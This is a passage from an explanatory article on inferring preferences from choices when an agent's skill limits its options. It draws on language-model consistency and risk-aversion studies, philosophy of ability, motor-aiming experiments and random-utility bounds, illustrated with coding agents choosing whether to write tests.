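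The small models did even worse when they had to give all 25 answers at once. Qwen's score fell from 0.980 to 0.739 with risky assets, and Llama's from 0.968 to 0.756 with money for oneself and a stranger. In the standard format, each question came separately, with the earlier conversation still visible to the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning. Alternatively, a model may stay consistent partly by imitating its earlier answers, in which case the standard format would overstate its consistency across separate conversations.

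Weaker models fail more often, and in formats that stronger models handle well, which suggests that many of these failures are due to lack of skill. Only one of the 800 standard runs contained any invalid answers, so the missing skill isn't making the points add up to 100. The registry entry for *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* lists two human experiments, scheduled for July to September 2026, on whether the same design choices affect people similarly.

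A model can be more consistent without being more human-like. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that answers to preference questions become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced, whereas GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than the human subjects.

Assigning the model a role has produced conflicting results. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reported average indices of 0.127 for OpenAI's o1-mini in the role of a biotechnology expert, 0.298 in the role of an economist, and 0.916 for a basic agent with no specialism. Wen concludes that specialisation undermines economic rationality. But the basic agent had 99 GARP violations in 100 runs, compared with 88 for the biotechnologist and 100 for the economist, so the roles can't have caused the model's inconsistency and at most made it more severe.

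The size of the drop is also suspicious. With two goods and a fixed budget, an index of 0.127 is possible only if each good's price changes about eightfold between some pair of rounds. The same table gives GPT-3.5 an index of 0.873 and cites the 2023 study, but that study reported at least 0.997 in the standard format. Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas, including several occupations, on four models and two kinds of task, and found no significant effect on consistency in any of 112 comparisons. Their evidence is stronger, though it doesn't cover o1-mini.

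In other games, such as dividing money with another player, the personas did change the models' choices in 36% of comparisons. A model can therefore be consistent within each role but have different preferences from one role to another. Andrews recommends testing one role at a time, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

### Reading utility from a model's scores

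Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, go beyond the choice itself to the numbers that produce it. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. If the only permitted answers are A and B, with scores u_A and u_B, the odds are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the output is. Economists use the same formula for a chooser who adds random noise (of a type called Gumbel) to the utility of each option and picks the highest total. The scores can therefore stand in for utilities. Within a single menu this is true of any scores whatever, so the real question is whether the implied utilities stay the same from one menu to the next.

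The researchers tested twelve models from six developers, all of which answer without reasoning first. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), and the model replied with one letter. The researchers read the scores for each letter directly from the seven models with public weights. For the other five, they estimated the odds of each letter on most questions by asking repeatedly. They also asked each question with the portfolios in reverse order to average out any bias towards one position. Six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1, check whether the answers are consistent with a stable utility function.

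| Diagnostic | What a perfect score requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability is on the listed letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | A and B are equally likely when they describe the same portfolio | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk is always the likelier choice | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Comparing three portfolios in pairs never produces a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
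| Continuity | As a portfolio improves gradually from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

Completeness scores reflect format more than preference. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest because it put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two letters, and Buchanan and Foster note that some models tend to begin with formatting symbols.

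The reflexivity and independence scores are hard to compare across models because they depend on how strongly a model responds to any change in its options. A model whose odds of choosing a portfolio barely change when the portfolio improves will also barely react to an irrelevant third option, so it will score well. Among the seven open models, more responsive models almost always have lower independence scores. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained three copies of one model towards the same attitude to risk but with different responsiveness. Doubling the responsiveness lowered the independence score from 0.95 to 0.86, and doubling it again lowered the score to 0.50.

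Llama 3.1 8B had the best reflexivity score, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.001. Measured in units of return, however, Llama had the larger bias toward the option listed first. Being option A was worth about as much to Llama as 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return, compared with about 2.2 points for Qwen.

To estimate risk aversion, the researchers assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has utility μ − β(μ² + σ²), so a larger β means more risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. Between a portfolio with a 6% expected return and a 20% standard deviation and one with 10% and 35%, the formula favors the first when β exceeds about 0.0045, so Qwen would take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. Models from the same company also differed, with OpenAI's two at 0.004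 and 0.007 and Meta's two at 0.005 and 0.009.

### Whether the model has the preference

Buchanan and Foster say their findings broadly support treating language models as agents with stable, measurable preferences, though they acknowledge that the strength of a preference changes with how the options are presented. The obvious objection is that the answers depend on wording and order, so the estimates reflect the question as much as the model.

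Their own checks partly support this objection, since for some models a change of wording altered β as much as a change of model. They tried two other wordings on the seven open models. Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004 under both, which took it from the most risk-averse model to somewhere in the middle. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.009 to 0.006 under one wording and to 0.0002 under the other, which made it almost indifferent to risk. Google's Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 throughout.

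The order of the two portfolios mattered mainly when the choice was close. When one portfolio had both higher return and lower risk, the open models always chose it, whichever position it was in. When higher return came with higher risk, they picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time, so position decided those answers. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios scored equally under the fitted formula. Position bias is harmless if the chooser is indifferent, but the 14% is a problem because the estimates are about trade-offs between risk and return.

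The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their formula with β set at 0.0045, then estimated β from questions it hadn't seen in training and got 0.00456. For a second copy, trained towards 0.0001, the estimate was 0.000087. The method can therefore recover a known preference, but this doesn't show that a model without this training has one equally well defined.

The models reliably prefer more return with less risk, and β stayed positive in all 21 combinations of open model and wording, though only barely in one, so it is reasonable to call them risk-averse in this kind of question. But the value of β depends on the prompt as well as the model. Andrews proposes testing for this by asking the same question in several wordings and counting any contradictions as violations. Passing would be stronger evidence that a model has a preference about the portfolios themselves, though Andrews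 stresses that the preference could still be a terrible one.

### Answers before and after reasoning

A model that must answer with a single letter has no room to reason first. Buchanan and Foster describe what they measure as the default preference a model has before it reasons. They repeated the experiment with four small models that had to explain their reasoning before answering.

| | β, immediate answer | β, after reasoning |
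|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Reasoning made two models less averse to risk and two more so, and Gemma replaced Ministral as the most risk-averse. It also increased position bias in all four models and reversed its direction in Qwen. For Llama, the value of the first position rose from 4.5 points of return to about 14. Andrews cites a more encouraging result from Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models using more reasoning tokens followed the standard axioms of choice under risk more closely.

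Neither the immediate answer nor the answer given after reasoning necessarily shows the model's true preference. Reasoning may correct a misreading, but it may also produce arguments for the option the model already favoured. To predict a model's behaviour, an observer should test it in the mode in which people will use it, because estimates from immediate answers are a weak guide to how an agent acts after reasoning at length.

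### Naming an option and carrying it out

In some jobs, the model only has to name an option. If it advises a client on which of two funds to buy and a broker carries out the trade, its feasible set is the same as in the experiment, so preferences estimated from similar questions are directly relevant.

A coding agent has to produce what it chooses. Suppose a developer asks a model whether it would rather deliver a patch without tests in 10 minutes or a tested one in 25, then repeats the question with different delivery times. The model might answer with perfect consistency, choosing the tested patch whenever it takes less than half an hour, and still be unable to write a usable test. Its answers would rank descriptions of patches, including some it could never deliver. If it later returned a patch without tests, the developer could not conclude that its preference had changed or that its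 answers had been insincere.

The two situations also differ in token use. Answering "tested" takes no more tokens than answering "plain", whereas writing the tests may take thousands. A model that can write them may therefore choose them in the questionnaire and skip them on the job, even if it weighs tests against tokens the same way in both. Stating the number of tokens in the question helps only if the model gives tokens it reads about as much weight as tokens it has to use. To find out, an observer has to establish what the model can do and then set tasks that it must carry out, as *Measuring a language model's skill and then its use of that skill* describes.

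## What counts as something an agent can do

With a skill limit, the feasible set includes only what the agent can do, so its contents depend on what "can" means. The main definitions differ even on simple cases, such as whether someone who doesn't know the code to a locked safe can open it.

### Having the right actions and knowing which they are

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code and shuts down after one wrong entry. A person can press every key, so some sequence of presses would open it. If "can" only means that such a sequence exists, the person can open the safe.

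That definition accounts well for external constraints, such as a broken keypad that stops anyone from opening a safe. But it hardly accounts for skill. Any computer program is a sequence of tokens, and a language model can produce each token, so by that definition every model with a long enough output can write every program. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, therefore separate an agent's actions from its capabilities. In their example of an agent playing a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the actions are keystrokes, and the capabilities are the results the agent can achieve by working out which keys to press, such as defeating the monster Ganon. A better planning algorithm may give the agent more capabilities even if the available keys stay the same.

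Logicians have tried to define the know-how that the person at the safe lacks. In an early *logic of knowing how*, an agent knows how to reach a goal from a starting condition if there is a finite sequence of actions that the agent can always complete from there and that always ends at the goal. If the code is 4719, pressing 4, 7, 1 and 9 is such a sequence, so the person counts as knowing how to open the safe.

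*Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2021) avoids this result by grouping together plans that the agent doesn't know lead to different outcomes. The agent knows how to reach the goal only if there is a group in which every plan works. For the person at the safe, all 10,000 codes belong to one group, and 9,999 of them fail. The paper's example is a baker who can beat, fold and whip a mixture, and knows that these are different actions, but doesn't realise that they can produce different cakes.

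They also drop the earlier logic's rule that anyone who knows how to get from A to B and from B to C knows how to get from A to C, because the agent may not have worked out how to combine the two steps. For instance, a coding agent might be able to work out a function's correct output, and to write a test given that output, but never think of doing one after the other.

Whether someone knows a plan can depend on how much time they have. If the safe allowed unlimited attempts, entering every code from 0000 to 9999 would open it whatever the code was. At five seconds per code, this would take up to 14 hours. The person would then have "the safe open by tomorrow" as an option, but not "the safe open in a minute."

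An agent may also be unaware of an action it could take, and so never consider a plan that includes it (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic*). The shopper who overlooked the cheaper pack of peanuts was in this position.

### Reliability, luck and trying

Requiring a plan that never fails is too strict a test for most skills. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a case at the opposite extreme, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once and can't do it again. The hit shows that the throw was possible, but most people would say this player can't hit the bullseye, because they expect someone with that ability to succeed reliably.

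No particular success rate is obviously the right threshold for ability. Even professionals often miss the bullseye, so requiring 95% success would mean that they can't hit it, while requiring 1% might mean that a beginner can. The rate also depends on the conditions. Schwarz (2020) notes in *Objects of Choice* that, in one sense, a person can play the piano even when there is no piano around. This is a *general ability*, whereas playing here and now also takes a piano. A feasible set contains only what the agent can do here and now, and an overall success rate isn't enough to determine that. A coding agent that writes usable tests 1% of the time may have a 1% chance on every occasion, or it may always succeed with one kind of code that makes up 1% of its work and always fail with the rest.

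Another common definition is that an agent can do whatever it would succeed at if it tried. This gives the right answer for the darts player, who would nearly always miss. The definition's implications are less clear for an agent that can't try. For example, a person with severe arachnophobia may have a working arm and a spider within reach, but be too frightened to try to touch it.

Schwarz uses a different definition to avoid such problems. An agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. But Schwarz leaves open whether wanting to touch the spider is a possible change in this person's desires. If it is, leaving the spider alone reveals a strong dislike of touching it. If it isn't, touching the spider was never an option, and leaving it alone reveals nothing. (An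 observer might offer a reward and see whether the person responds, an approach that *Whether incentives can separate cannot from will not* examines.)

Verma and colleagues discover an AI agent's capabilities by asking it to move between states in a simulator and recording whether it gets there. The planning agents they study pursue the goals they receive, but an agent that doesn't do so could fail because it never tried.

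### Decisions or outward acts

Philosophers also disagree about whether options are decisions, which happen in the mind, or outward acts. The dispute began with a question about decision theory, under which an agent should choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average utility of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, asks which options the agent should compare.

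Hedden's main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast creek with water up to mid-thigh. She can ford it, but she seriously doubts that she can. If "ford the creek" is one of her options, it has the highest expected utility, because the calculation leaves out the chance that she tries and fails. But it would be strange to call her irrational for turning back.

Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. To support the last condition, Hedden imagines a twin of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires and faces a similar creek, but isn't able to ford it. If fording were an option for Jane and not for her twin, neither could tell from her own thoughts which options she had. Hedden's solution is to treat options as decisions. Both women can decide to ford the creek,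 even though only Jane is able to do it, because which decisions they can make depends only on what they believe and want.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that no account of options can require ability and also make options depend only on the agent's mind. In slightly condensed form, the argument runs:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who dies an instant later.
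2. The duplicate can't carry out any option, because even a decision takes time.
3. Options require ability, so the duplicate has no options.
4. If options depend only on mental state, the agent has the same options as the duplicate, which is none.
5. So nobody ever has any options.

The second premise is the easiest to question, since Hedden holds that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide. Koon replies that actual people do need time, so the argument would still leave all of them without options. Koon still requires that agents be able to do whatever counts as an option for them, but rejects the claim that their options depend only on their minds.

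Hedden had already considered a demon who would strike a person down for being about to make a certain decision, and replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to such a person. Koon objects with the case of a person who can invest some savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper, while an unseen guardian angel would block only the decision to jump. If the person buys the tickets, the angel never acts, and it still seems fair to criticise the person for not investing. Hedden later limited the exemption to demons that block the option that seems best. Koon responds with an imp that blocks investing, and points out that jumping into the woodchipper would still be irrational when the person could buy tickets instead.

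Koon's argument succeeds against the view that options depend only on the mind. Schwarz agrees that the mere possibility of such demons refutes this view, though Schwarz would leave these cases out of decision theory. But Koon's argument doesn't make "ford the creek" one of Jane's options. Koon's own options are far smaller, each specifying what the agent does with every muscle and mental faculty under its control over a short interval. On both views, an observer who sees Jane turn back can't conclude that she prefers her side of the creek to the far side, because she chose between turning back and *trying* to cross.

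Neither view gives an observer a convenient set of options. Decisions are hard to observe, and ordinary descriptions of them are often too coarse. In an example Schwarz takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle, and all of them count as deciding to shoot at the target. Koon's options are too numerous to list. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be the next token. Skill hardly limits which tokens a model can produce, and a single token is too small to reveal a preference about tests.

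### Actions as lotteries

Jeffrey proposed treating an option as a set of probabilities over results. Schwarz illustrates this with a robot that can send its motors a command to move left. If the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that something will stop it, its option is an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying put. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, the odds may become 50–50.

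Schwarz objects that Jeffrey's proposal doesn't explain how the robot arrives at these odds. In Schwarz's version, the option is the internal command, and the robot learns from experience what tends to follow each one. AI researchers commonly use a similar method based on a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each new state after a given command in a given state.

An agent's skill then determines the odds. Let P(o | a, k) be the probability of result o when an agent with skill k takes action a, and let U(o) be the utility of that result. The expected utility of the action is

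Σ P(o | a, k) U(o),

summed over all possible results. Suppose getting across the creek has a utility of 10 for Jane, turning back 6, and being swept away −20, and that she has an 80% chance of getting across. Trying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so she turns back, even though she would rather be on the other side. This calculation depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which had no meaning when utility only represented a ranking.

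On this view, the skill-limited set contains lotteries. More skill still adds options without removing any, because someone with a steady hand can also shake it on purpose.

### Pointing at a target with a measured scatter

Psychologists can measure these odds directly for simple movements. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) describes an experiment by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy in which people had to touch a screen very quickly. The screen showed a green circle and a red circle that partly overlapped, each with a radius of about 9 mm. Touching the green circle won 100 points, and touching the red one lost either 100 or 500. A touch in the overlap counted for both. Because fast movements are imprecise, touches scattered around the point where the person aimed. The researchers first measured this scatter, then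 compared each person's results with those expected from aiming at the point that would win the most on average.

The calculation is easier to show in a simplified version with vertical strips, where only sideways error matters. Suppose the strips are 18 mm wide and the red one's centre is 13.5 mm left of the green one's, so they overlap by 4.5 mm. The penalty is 500, and the person's scatter has a standard deviation of 4 mm.

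| Aim point, right of the green centre | Chance of touching green | Chance of touching red | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 97.6% | 13.0% | 32 |
| 4 mm | 89.4% | 1.7% | 81 |
| 8 mm | 59.9% | 0.1% | 59 |

Aiming at the centre hits green most often but incurs too many penalties, and aiming 8 mm away misses green too often. The best aim point is about 4.2 mm from the centre. For someone with only 2 mm of scatter, it is about 2.7 mm, so two people who care equally about points should aim at different places if their scatter differs.

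In the real experiment, people moved their aim away from the red circle as the conditions changed. They won between 92.0% and 106.9% of what the best aim point would earn on average; scores can exceed 100% through luck. This suggests that people choose among lotteries whose odds depend on their own skill, at least in this simple task.

The experimenters set the points, so they knew roughly what people were trying to maximise. An observer who didn't know could use the scatter to infer it. In the strip example, the ratio of penalty to reward that makes aim point m the best is approximately

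exp[13.5(2m − 4.5) / (2σ²)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter. An aim point of 4.2 mm with 4 mm of scatter implies a ratio of about 5, which is correct. If the observer wrongly believed that the scatter was 2 mm, the same aim point would imply a ratio of about 625. The observer would conclude that this person was terrified of the red strip, when the person was merely less accurate than the observer thought.

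People can also reduce their scatter by moving more slowly. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, tested this with a target whose value fell steadily to zero, so a slower, more accurate touch was worth less. The performance of 13 of the 16 people was indistinguishable from the best possible. The scatter at one speed is therefore only part of a person's skill, and an observer needs to know how it changes with speed. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*, however, reports worse planning in a timing task with asymmetric gains.

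Zhang and colleagues also show that near-optimal winnings don't prove that people know their own scatter. They simulated a person who wrongly believed that touches were spread evenly over a circle. In the original experiment, this person would have aimed within 1 mm of the best point on average and won 97% of the maximum.

They therefore designed a more sensitive test. After measuring how 18 people's touches scattered, they showed each person pairs of targets, a circle and a rectangle, and asked which would be easier to hit. At the end, the participants would try to hit a few of the targets they had chosen, for equal cash rewards. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, so a tall rectangle was easier to hit than a wide one of the same size. Eight people chose as if they were comparing only areas. Of the other ten, eight chose as if their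 scatter was the same in both directions.

An observer who knew only the true odds could misread these choices. A person who picks a large target over an easier one would seem to prefer large targets, when they have actually misjudged their own aim. Inferring a preference therefore requires knowing both the true odds and the odds the chooser believes they face.

### An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts

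Suppose a coding agent has a 1% chance of producing usable tests for a certain piece of code each time it tries. When it fails, it notices, deletes the tests and returns the patch alone. It has time for one attempt, but it doesn't try and returns the patch alone. What we should infer from this about its preference for tests depends on how we define "can".

| What "can" requires | What the skill-limited set contains | What returning the patch alone reveals |
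|---|---|---|
| Some sequence of tokens would work | The patch with tests | The agent likes the patch alone at least as much as the patch with tests |
| The agent knows a plan that works | No patch with tests | Nothing about tests |
| The agent succeeds reliably, say 90% of the time | No patch with tests | Nothing about tests |
| The agent would succeed if it tried | The patch with tests, on about 1 occasion in 100 | Nothing about tests on most occasions, and the observer can't tell which are the exceptions |
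| The agent can decide to try | A decision to try | The agent likes not trying at least as much as trying |
| The agent can enter a lottery | A 1% chance of usable tests, at the cost of an attempt | An upper limit on how much the agent values tests |

To calculate that limit, let v be how much more the agent values a patch with usable tests than a patch alone, and let c be how much it values the tokens and time used in one attempt, on the same scale. Trying gains 0.01v on average and uses up c. An agent that maximises expected utility and doesn't try must therefore have v ≤ 100c. It may place no value on tests, or value them as much as the tokens and time used in 99 attempts. An observer who thought the agent always succeeded would conclude that v ≤ c, and could underestimate how much the agent values tests by a factor of almost 100.

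Allowing more attempts changes some of the table. With 100 independent attempts, the agent has a 63% chance of at least one success, and with 459 it has a 99% chance. Under the reliability definition, the skill-limited set would then include the patch with tests, and choosing the patch alone would reveal a preference for it over a tested patch that arrives after all those attempts. The limit on v stays the same if the agent can stop once it succeeds, because it needs 100 attempts on average, for a total of 100c. If the agent couldn't recognise a usable test, the extra attempts would be of little use because it wouldn't know which one to keep.

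A yes-or-no menu is a reasonable simplification when an agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Between those extremes, it is better to treat actions as lotteries, which requires no arbitrary cutoff for the success rate and keeps the evidence of how strong a preference is. (*Measuring a language model's skill and then its use of that skill* describes another approach, which considers all the policies available at a given capability level.) But the limit of 100c assumes that the agent knows its own success rate. If it believed that it would succeed only once in 1,000 attempts, it might not try even if it valued tests at 900c.

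## What choices reveal when the feasible set is unknown

The tea and coffee shopper violated GARP by buying (2, 4) when tea cost 1 and coffee cost 2, then (4, 2) when the prices were reversed. Each time, the shopper could have afforded the other bundle.

Now suppose the shopper is a café robot that has to brew whatever it buys, so that (2, 4) means two pots of tea and four of coffee. Its feasible set contains only the bundles it can both pay for and brew. The observer knows the prices but has no record of what the robot can brew. For simplicity, assume that the robot either always succeeds or always fails at brewing a given bundle.

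### A skill limit that may change between choices

If the robot's skill may have differed between the two weeks, its choices need not conflict, but the preference we infer depends on how its skill differed. Perhaps it could brew no more than three pots of tea in the first week, which put (4, 2) out of reach. Then it could choose between the two bundles only in the second week, and it prefers (4, 2). Or perhaps a fault in the second week kept it from brewing more than three pots of coffee, which put (2, 4) out of reach. Then it could choose between them only in the first week, and it prefers (2, 4).

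If the skill limit can change freely from one occasion to the next, a record like this, however long, reveals nothing about how the robot trades tea against coffee. Suppose that on each occasion the robot could brew only the bundle it chose, or less of either drink. Then any robot that prefers more to less would have made the same choices.

It helps to assume that the robot never loses a skill. It brewed (2, 4) in the first week, so it could still have done so in the second, when it chose (4, 2) instead. It therefore likes (4, 2) at least as much as (2, 4). The first week's choice doesn't contradict this, because the robot may not yet have learned to brew (4, 2). But if it went back to (2, 4) in a third week at the first week's prices, a lack of skill could no longer explain the choice.

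*Revealed Preference with Limited Consideration* (Demuynck and Seel, 2018) derives tests for consumers who simplify their problem by considering only some options. The conditions it tests also follow from a model in which subjective prices determine what the consumer considers, and restricting those prices makes the tests stricter. For the robot, a subjective price might include the trouble of brewing a pot.

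### A skill limit that stays the same

If the skill limit is fixed, each choice shows that the robot can brew that bundle every week, so both bundles were feasible both times. If the robot only picks an option it strictly prefers to all the others, its two choices contradict each other, just as the shopper's did.

This holds for any two bundles the robot chose at some point. Its own choices show that both are within its skill, and the prices show whether it could afford one when it bought the other. So a fixed skill limit can't explain a loop of strict choices. The robot's preferences may have changed, or it may not reliably pick what it likes best. *What choices reveal when the agent may also plan badly* covers the second possibility.

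The observer doesn't need to know the rest of the feasible set for this test. Cosaert and Demuynck (2013), in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets*, mention work by Forges and Iehlé on data that record only the chosen bundles and whether each was available on the other occasions.

Some forecasts also remain valid. The consistent shopper bought (6, 2) and (2, 6), and was forecast to buy between 2 and 6 units of each drink in a third week, with 8 to spend and both drinks costing 1. A fixed but unknown skill limit leaves that range unchanged if choices are strict. Suppose the robot brewed (7, 1) in the third week, rejecting (6, 2). Then it could also have brewed (7, 1) in the first week, when that would have cost 9 and it chose (6, 2) instead, so the two choices would be inconsistent.

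### When extra units are beyond the agent's skill

The shopper's strict preferences followed from "more is better" and didn't need a separate assumption. In the first week, (4, 2) would have left 2 in change, enough for another pot of coffee, and the shopper still chose (2, 4). But suppose the robot can brew only six pots a week, in any combination. Both bundles use up that capacity, so the change would buy ingredients it can't use. If it cares only about the total number of pots, it is indifferent between the two bundles and could pick either, so its choices can violate GARP even though it always prefers more to less.

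The same problem arose for goods sold only in whole units, and the solution Polisson and Quah proposed there also works here. If the robot has another use for the money, the contradiction returns.

Alternatively, the observer may find evidence that a larger bundle was feasible. One such bundle is enough, because a loop needs only one strict step to be a contradiction. In an example from Polisson and Quah, again with whole units, a shopper facing prices of (3, 3) buys (1, 2) for 9 when (2, 0) would have cost 6. At prices of (6, 2), the shopper buys (2, 0) for 12 when (1, 2) would have cost 10. The remaining 2 would have bought one more unit of the second good, giving (1, 3). So (2, 0) is at least as good as (1, 3), which is better than (1, 2). But the first purchase implies that (1, 2) is at least as good as (2, 0), which is a contradiction.

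A third purchase by the robot could supply the evidence. Suppose it brews (5, 2) in a week with a larger budget. If its skill limit is fixed, it could also have brewed (5, 2) in the first week, for 9. It chose (2, 4) that week, so (2, 4) is at least as good as (5, 2) and therefore better than (4, 2), which contradicts its choice in the second week.

This argument assumes that an extra pot of tea is valuable without extra coffee. A robot whose customers always order the two together would gain nothing from the extra tea. An observer can assume that more of any one good is better, or only that more of every good at once is better. Cosaert and Demuynck show that the choice between these assumptions matters when the options form a finite list, but not with ordinary budgets. They reanalysed two experiments in which children chose from such lists, and the weaker assumption had higher predictive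 success in both.

### Bundles the agent never chose

An unknown skill limit makes comparisons with bundles that the robot never brewed especially unreliable. In the earlier example of consistent purchases, (6, 2) and (2, 6), the shopper could have bought (4, 3) for 10 in the first week but chose (6, 2), so the shopper liked (6, 2) at least as much. A robot that brewed (6, 2) might have liked (4, 3) best but been unable to brew it.

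If the robot can always brew less than it did, the observer knows that some unchosen bundles were feasible, such as (5, 2). But "more is better" already ranks (5, 2) below (6, 2), so the observer learns nothing new about the robot's preferences from the choice.

An observer can recover some comparisons by making an assumption about the shape of the skill limit. Suppose that if the robot can brew two bundles, it can also brew any mixture of them. Then it can make (4, 4), which is halfway between its two purchases, and therefore the smaller bundle (4, 3). The first week's choice then reveals that the robot likes (6, 2) at least as much as (4, 3). The assumption would be wrong if switching between drinks took up much of the robot's time.

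### When 30% choose the harder option

An observer may have only one choice from each of many agents. Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, noted that surveys often recorded who chose what but left out the feasible options that people had rejected. In Manski's framework, the share of people who choose option i is

P(i) = Σ Q(C) P(i | C),

summed over every menu C. Here Q(C) is the share of people who face menu C, and P(i | C) is the share of those people who choose i from it. The surveys gave P(i) and neither of the other two.

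Suppose 30% of a population of coding agents return a patch with tests, and the rest return a plain patch. Every agent can write a plain patch. If m is the share of agents that can write tests, and p is the share of those agents that prefer to return a patch with tests, then mp = 0.3.

| Share of agents able to write tests | Share of those able who prefer the tested patch |
|---|---|
| 30% | 100% |
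| 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 30% |

At least 30% of agents must be able to write tests, since 30% did. The share of able agents who prefer the tested patch is therefore between 30% and 100%, and the choices alone can't narrow that range. If a separate skill test showed that at least 60% of agents were able, the upper limit would fall to 50%.

These figures don't measure the preferences of agents that can't write tests. If half the population can write them, 60% of that half prefers the tested patch, but anywhere from none to all of the other half might prefer it too. To apply the 60% to everyone, the observer must assume that agents' menus don't depend on their preferences, which *Separate changes to goals and to skill* examines.

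### When the observer knows how common each menu is

In *Marginal stochastic choice*, Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025) consider an observer who knows how common each menu is but not which menu each choice was made from. For example, a grocery researcher may know a product's total sales and how often shops run out of it, but not what was on the shelf when a given customer bought something else. Similarly, a developer might test a sample of agents for skill and have a separate count of the patches that all the agents returned.

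Let λ(x) be the share of choices that go to option x, and μ(B) the share of occasions on which the menu is B. For every group of options A,

Σ λ(x) over all x in A ≥ Σ μ(B) over all menus B contained in A.

The right side is how often the chooser had only options from A. It had to choose from A each time, so A's share of choices can't be smaller. Suppose 20% of agents can write only a plain patch, 50% can also write a tested one, and the other 30% can write both of those and a patch with a formal proof that the code is correct. Plain patches must then make up at least 20% of choices, and plain and tested patches together at least 70%, which leaves at most 30% for proved ones. If choice shares satisfy all the inequalities, some pattern of choices from these menus could have produced them.

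The *random utility model* adds the assumption that each agent has a ranking and picks the highest option available, with rankings varying across the population. Azrieli and Rehbeck show that this assumption rules out no choice shares. The reason is easiest to see when all the agents have the same ranking.

| Ranking shared by all agents | Plain | Tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain first | 100% | 0% | 0% |
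| Tested first | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Proved, then tested, then plain | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Proved, then plain, then tested | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The choice shares that the inequalities allow form a four-sided region when plotted, and these four rows are its corners. A theorem Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 guarantees that the corners always correspond to rankings in this way. Every other point in the region is a weighted average of the corners, so a population that mixes the rankings in those proportions would produce those shares.

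Usually more than one mixture of rankings fits the observed choices. Suppose agents return 45% plain patches, 40% tested and 15% proved. Half of the agents might rank the options proved, plain, tested, while the other half put tested first. The same percentages could also come from a second population in which half rank the options proved, tested, plain, 31.25% put plain first and 18.75% put tested first. The share of agents that like the plain patch best is zero in the first population and almost a third in the second.

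Azrieli and Rehbeck derive an upper bound on the share of a population that can rank a given option first. The numerator is the option's share of choices minus the share of occasions when it was the only option. The denominator is the share of occasions when both it and at least one other option were available. For the plain patch, the bound is (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 31.25%, so the second population reaches it.

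They also give an example in which the choice shares can't reveal even what the majority prefers. The menus {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c} are equally common. One population is split equally among the rankings abc, bca and cab, and the other among acb, bac and cba. Each option gets a third of the choices in both populations, but two thirds of people prefer a to b in the first and b to a in the second.

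An observer who does not know which options each agent has can compensate by assuming more about the agents' preferences. If the observer assumes that every agent prefers a tested or proved patch to a plain one, the share of plain patches must equal the share of agents that can write only plain patches, which is 20% here. The observed share of 45% would refute this assumption. Someone who treats an agent's success rate as a measure of its skill makes a similar assumption, that the agent succeeds whenever it can.

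Another approach is to assume the Luce model, in which each option has a fixed weight and an agent picks each available option with probability proportional to its weight. Azrieli and Rehbeck prove that the menu shares and choice shares then determine the weights, unless the options split into two groups that never appear on the same menu. In the example, the proved patch gets 15% of all choices and is available 30% of the time, so its weight is 0.5. The other two choice shares then determine the remaining weights, which are about 0.19 for plain and 0.31 for tested.

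This precision depends on the odds between two options staying the same whatever other options are available. None of the twelve language models that Buchanan and Foster tested met that condition perfectly, and some were far from meeting it.

### A known minimum number of options

An observer who doesn't know how common each menu is may still know that every agent had at least a certain number of options. Barseghyan and colleagues show that if there are n options in all and each menu contains at least k of them, the chosen option is among the agent's n − k + 1 best, because at most n − k options are missing. With five options and at least four available, the agent must have chosen its best or second best.

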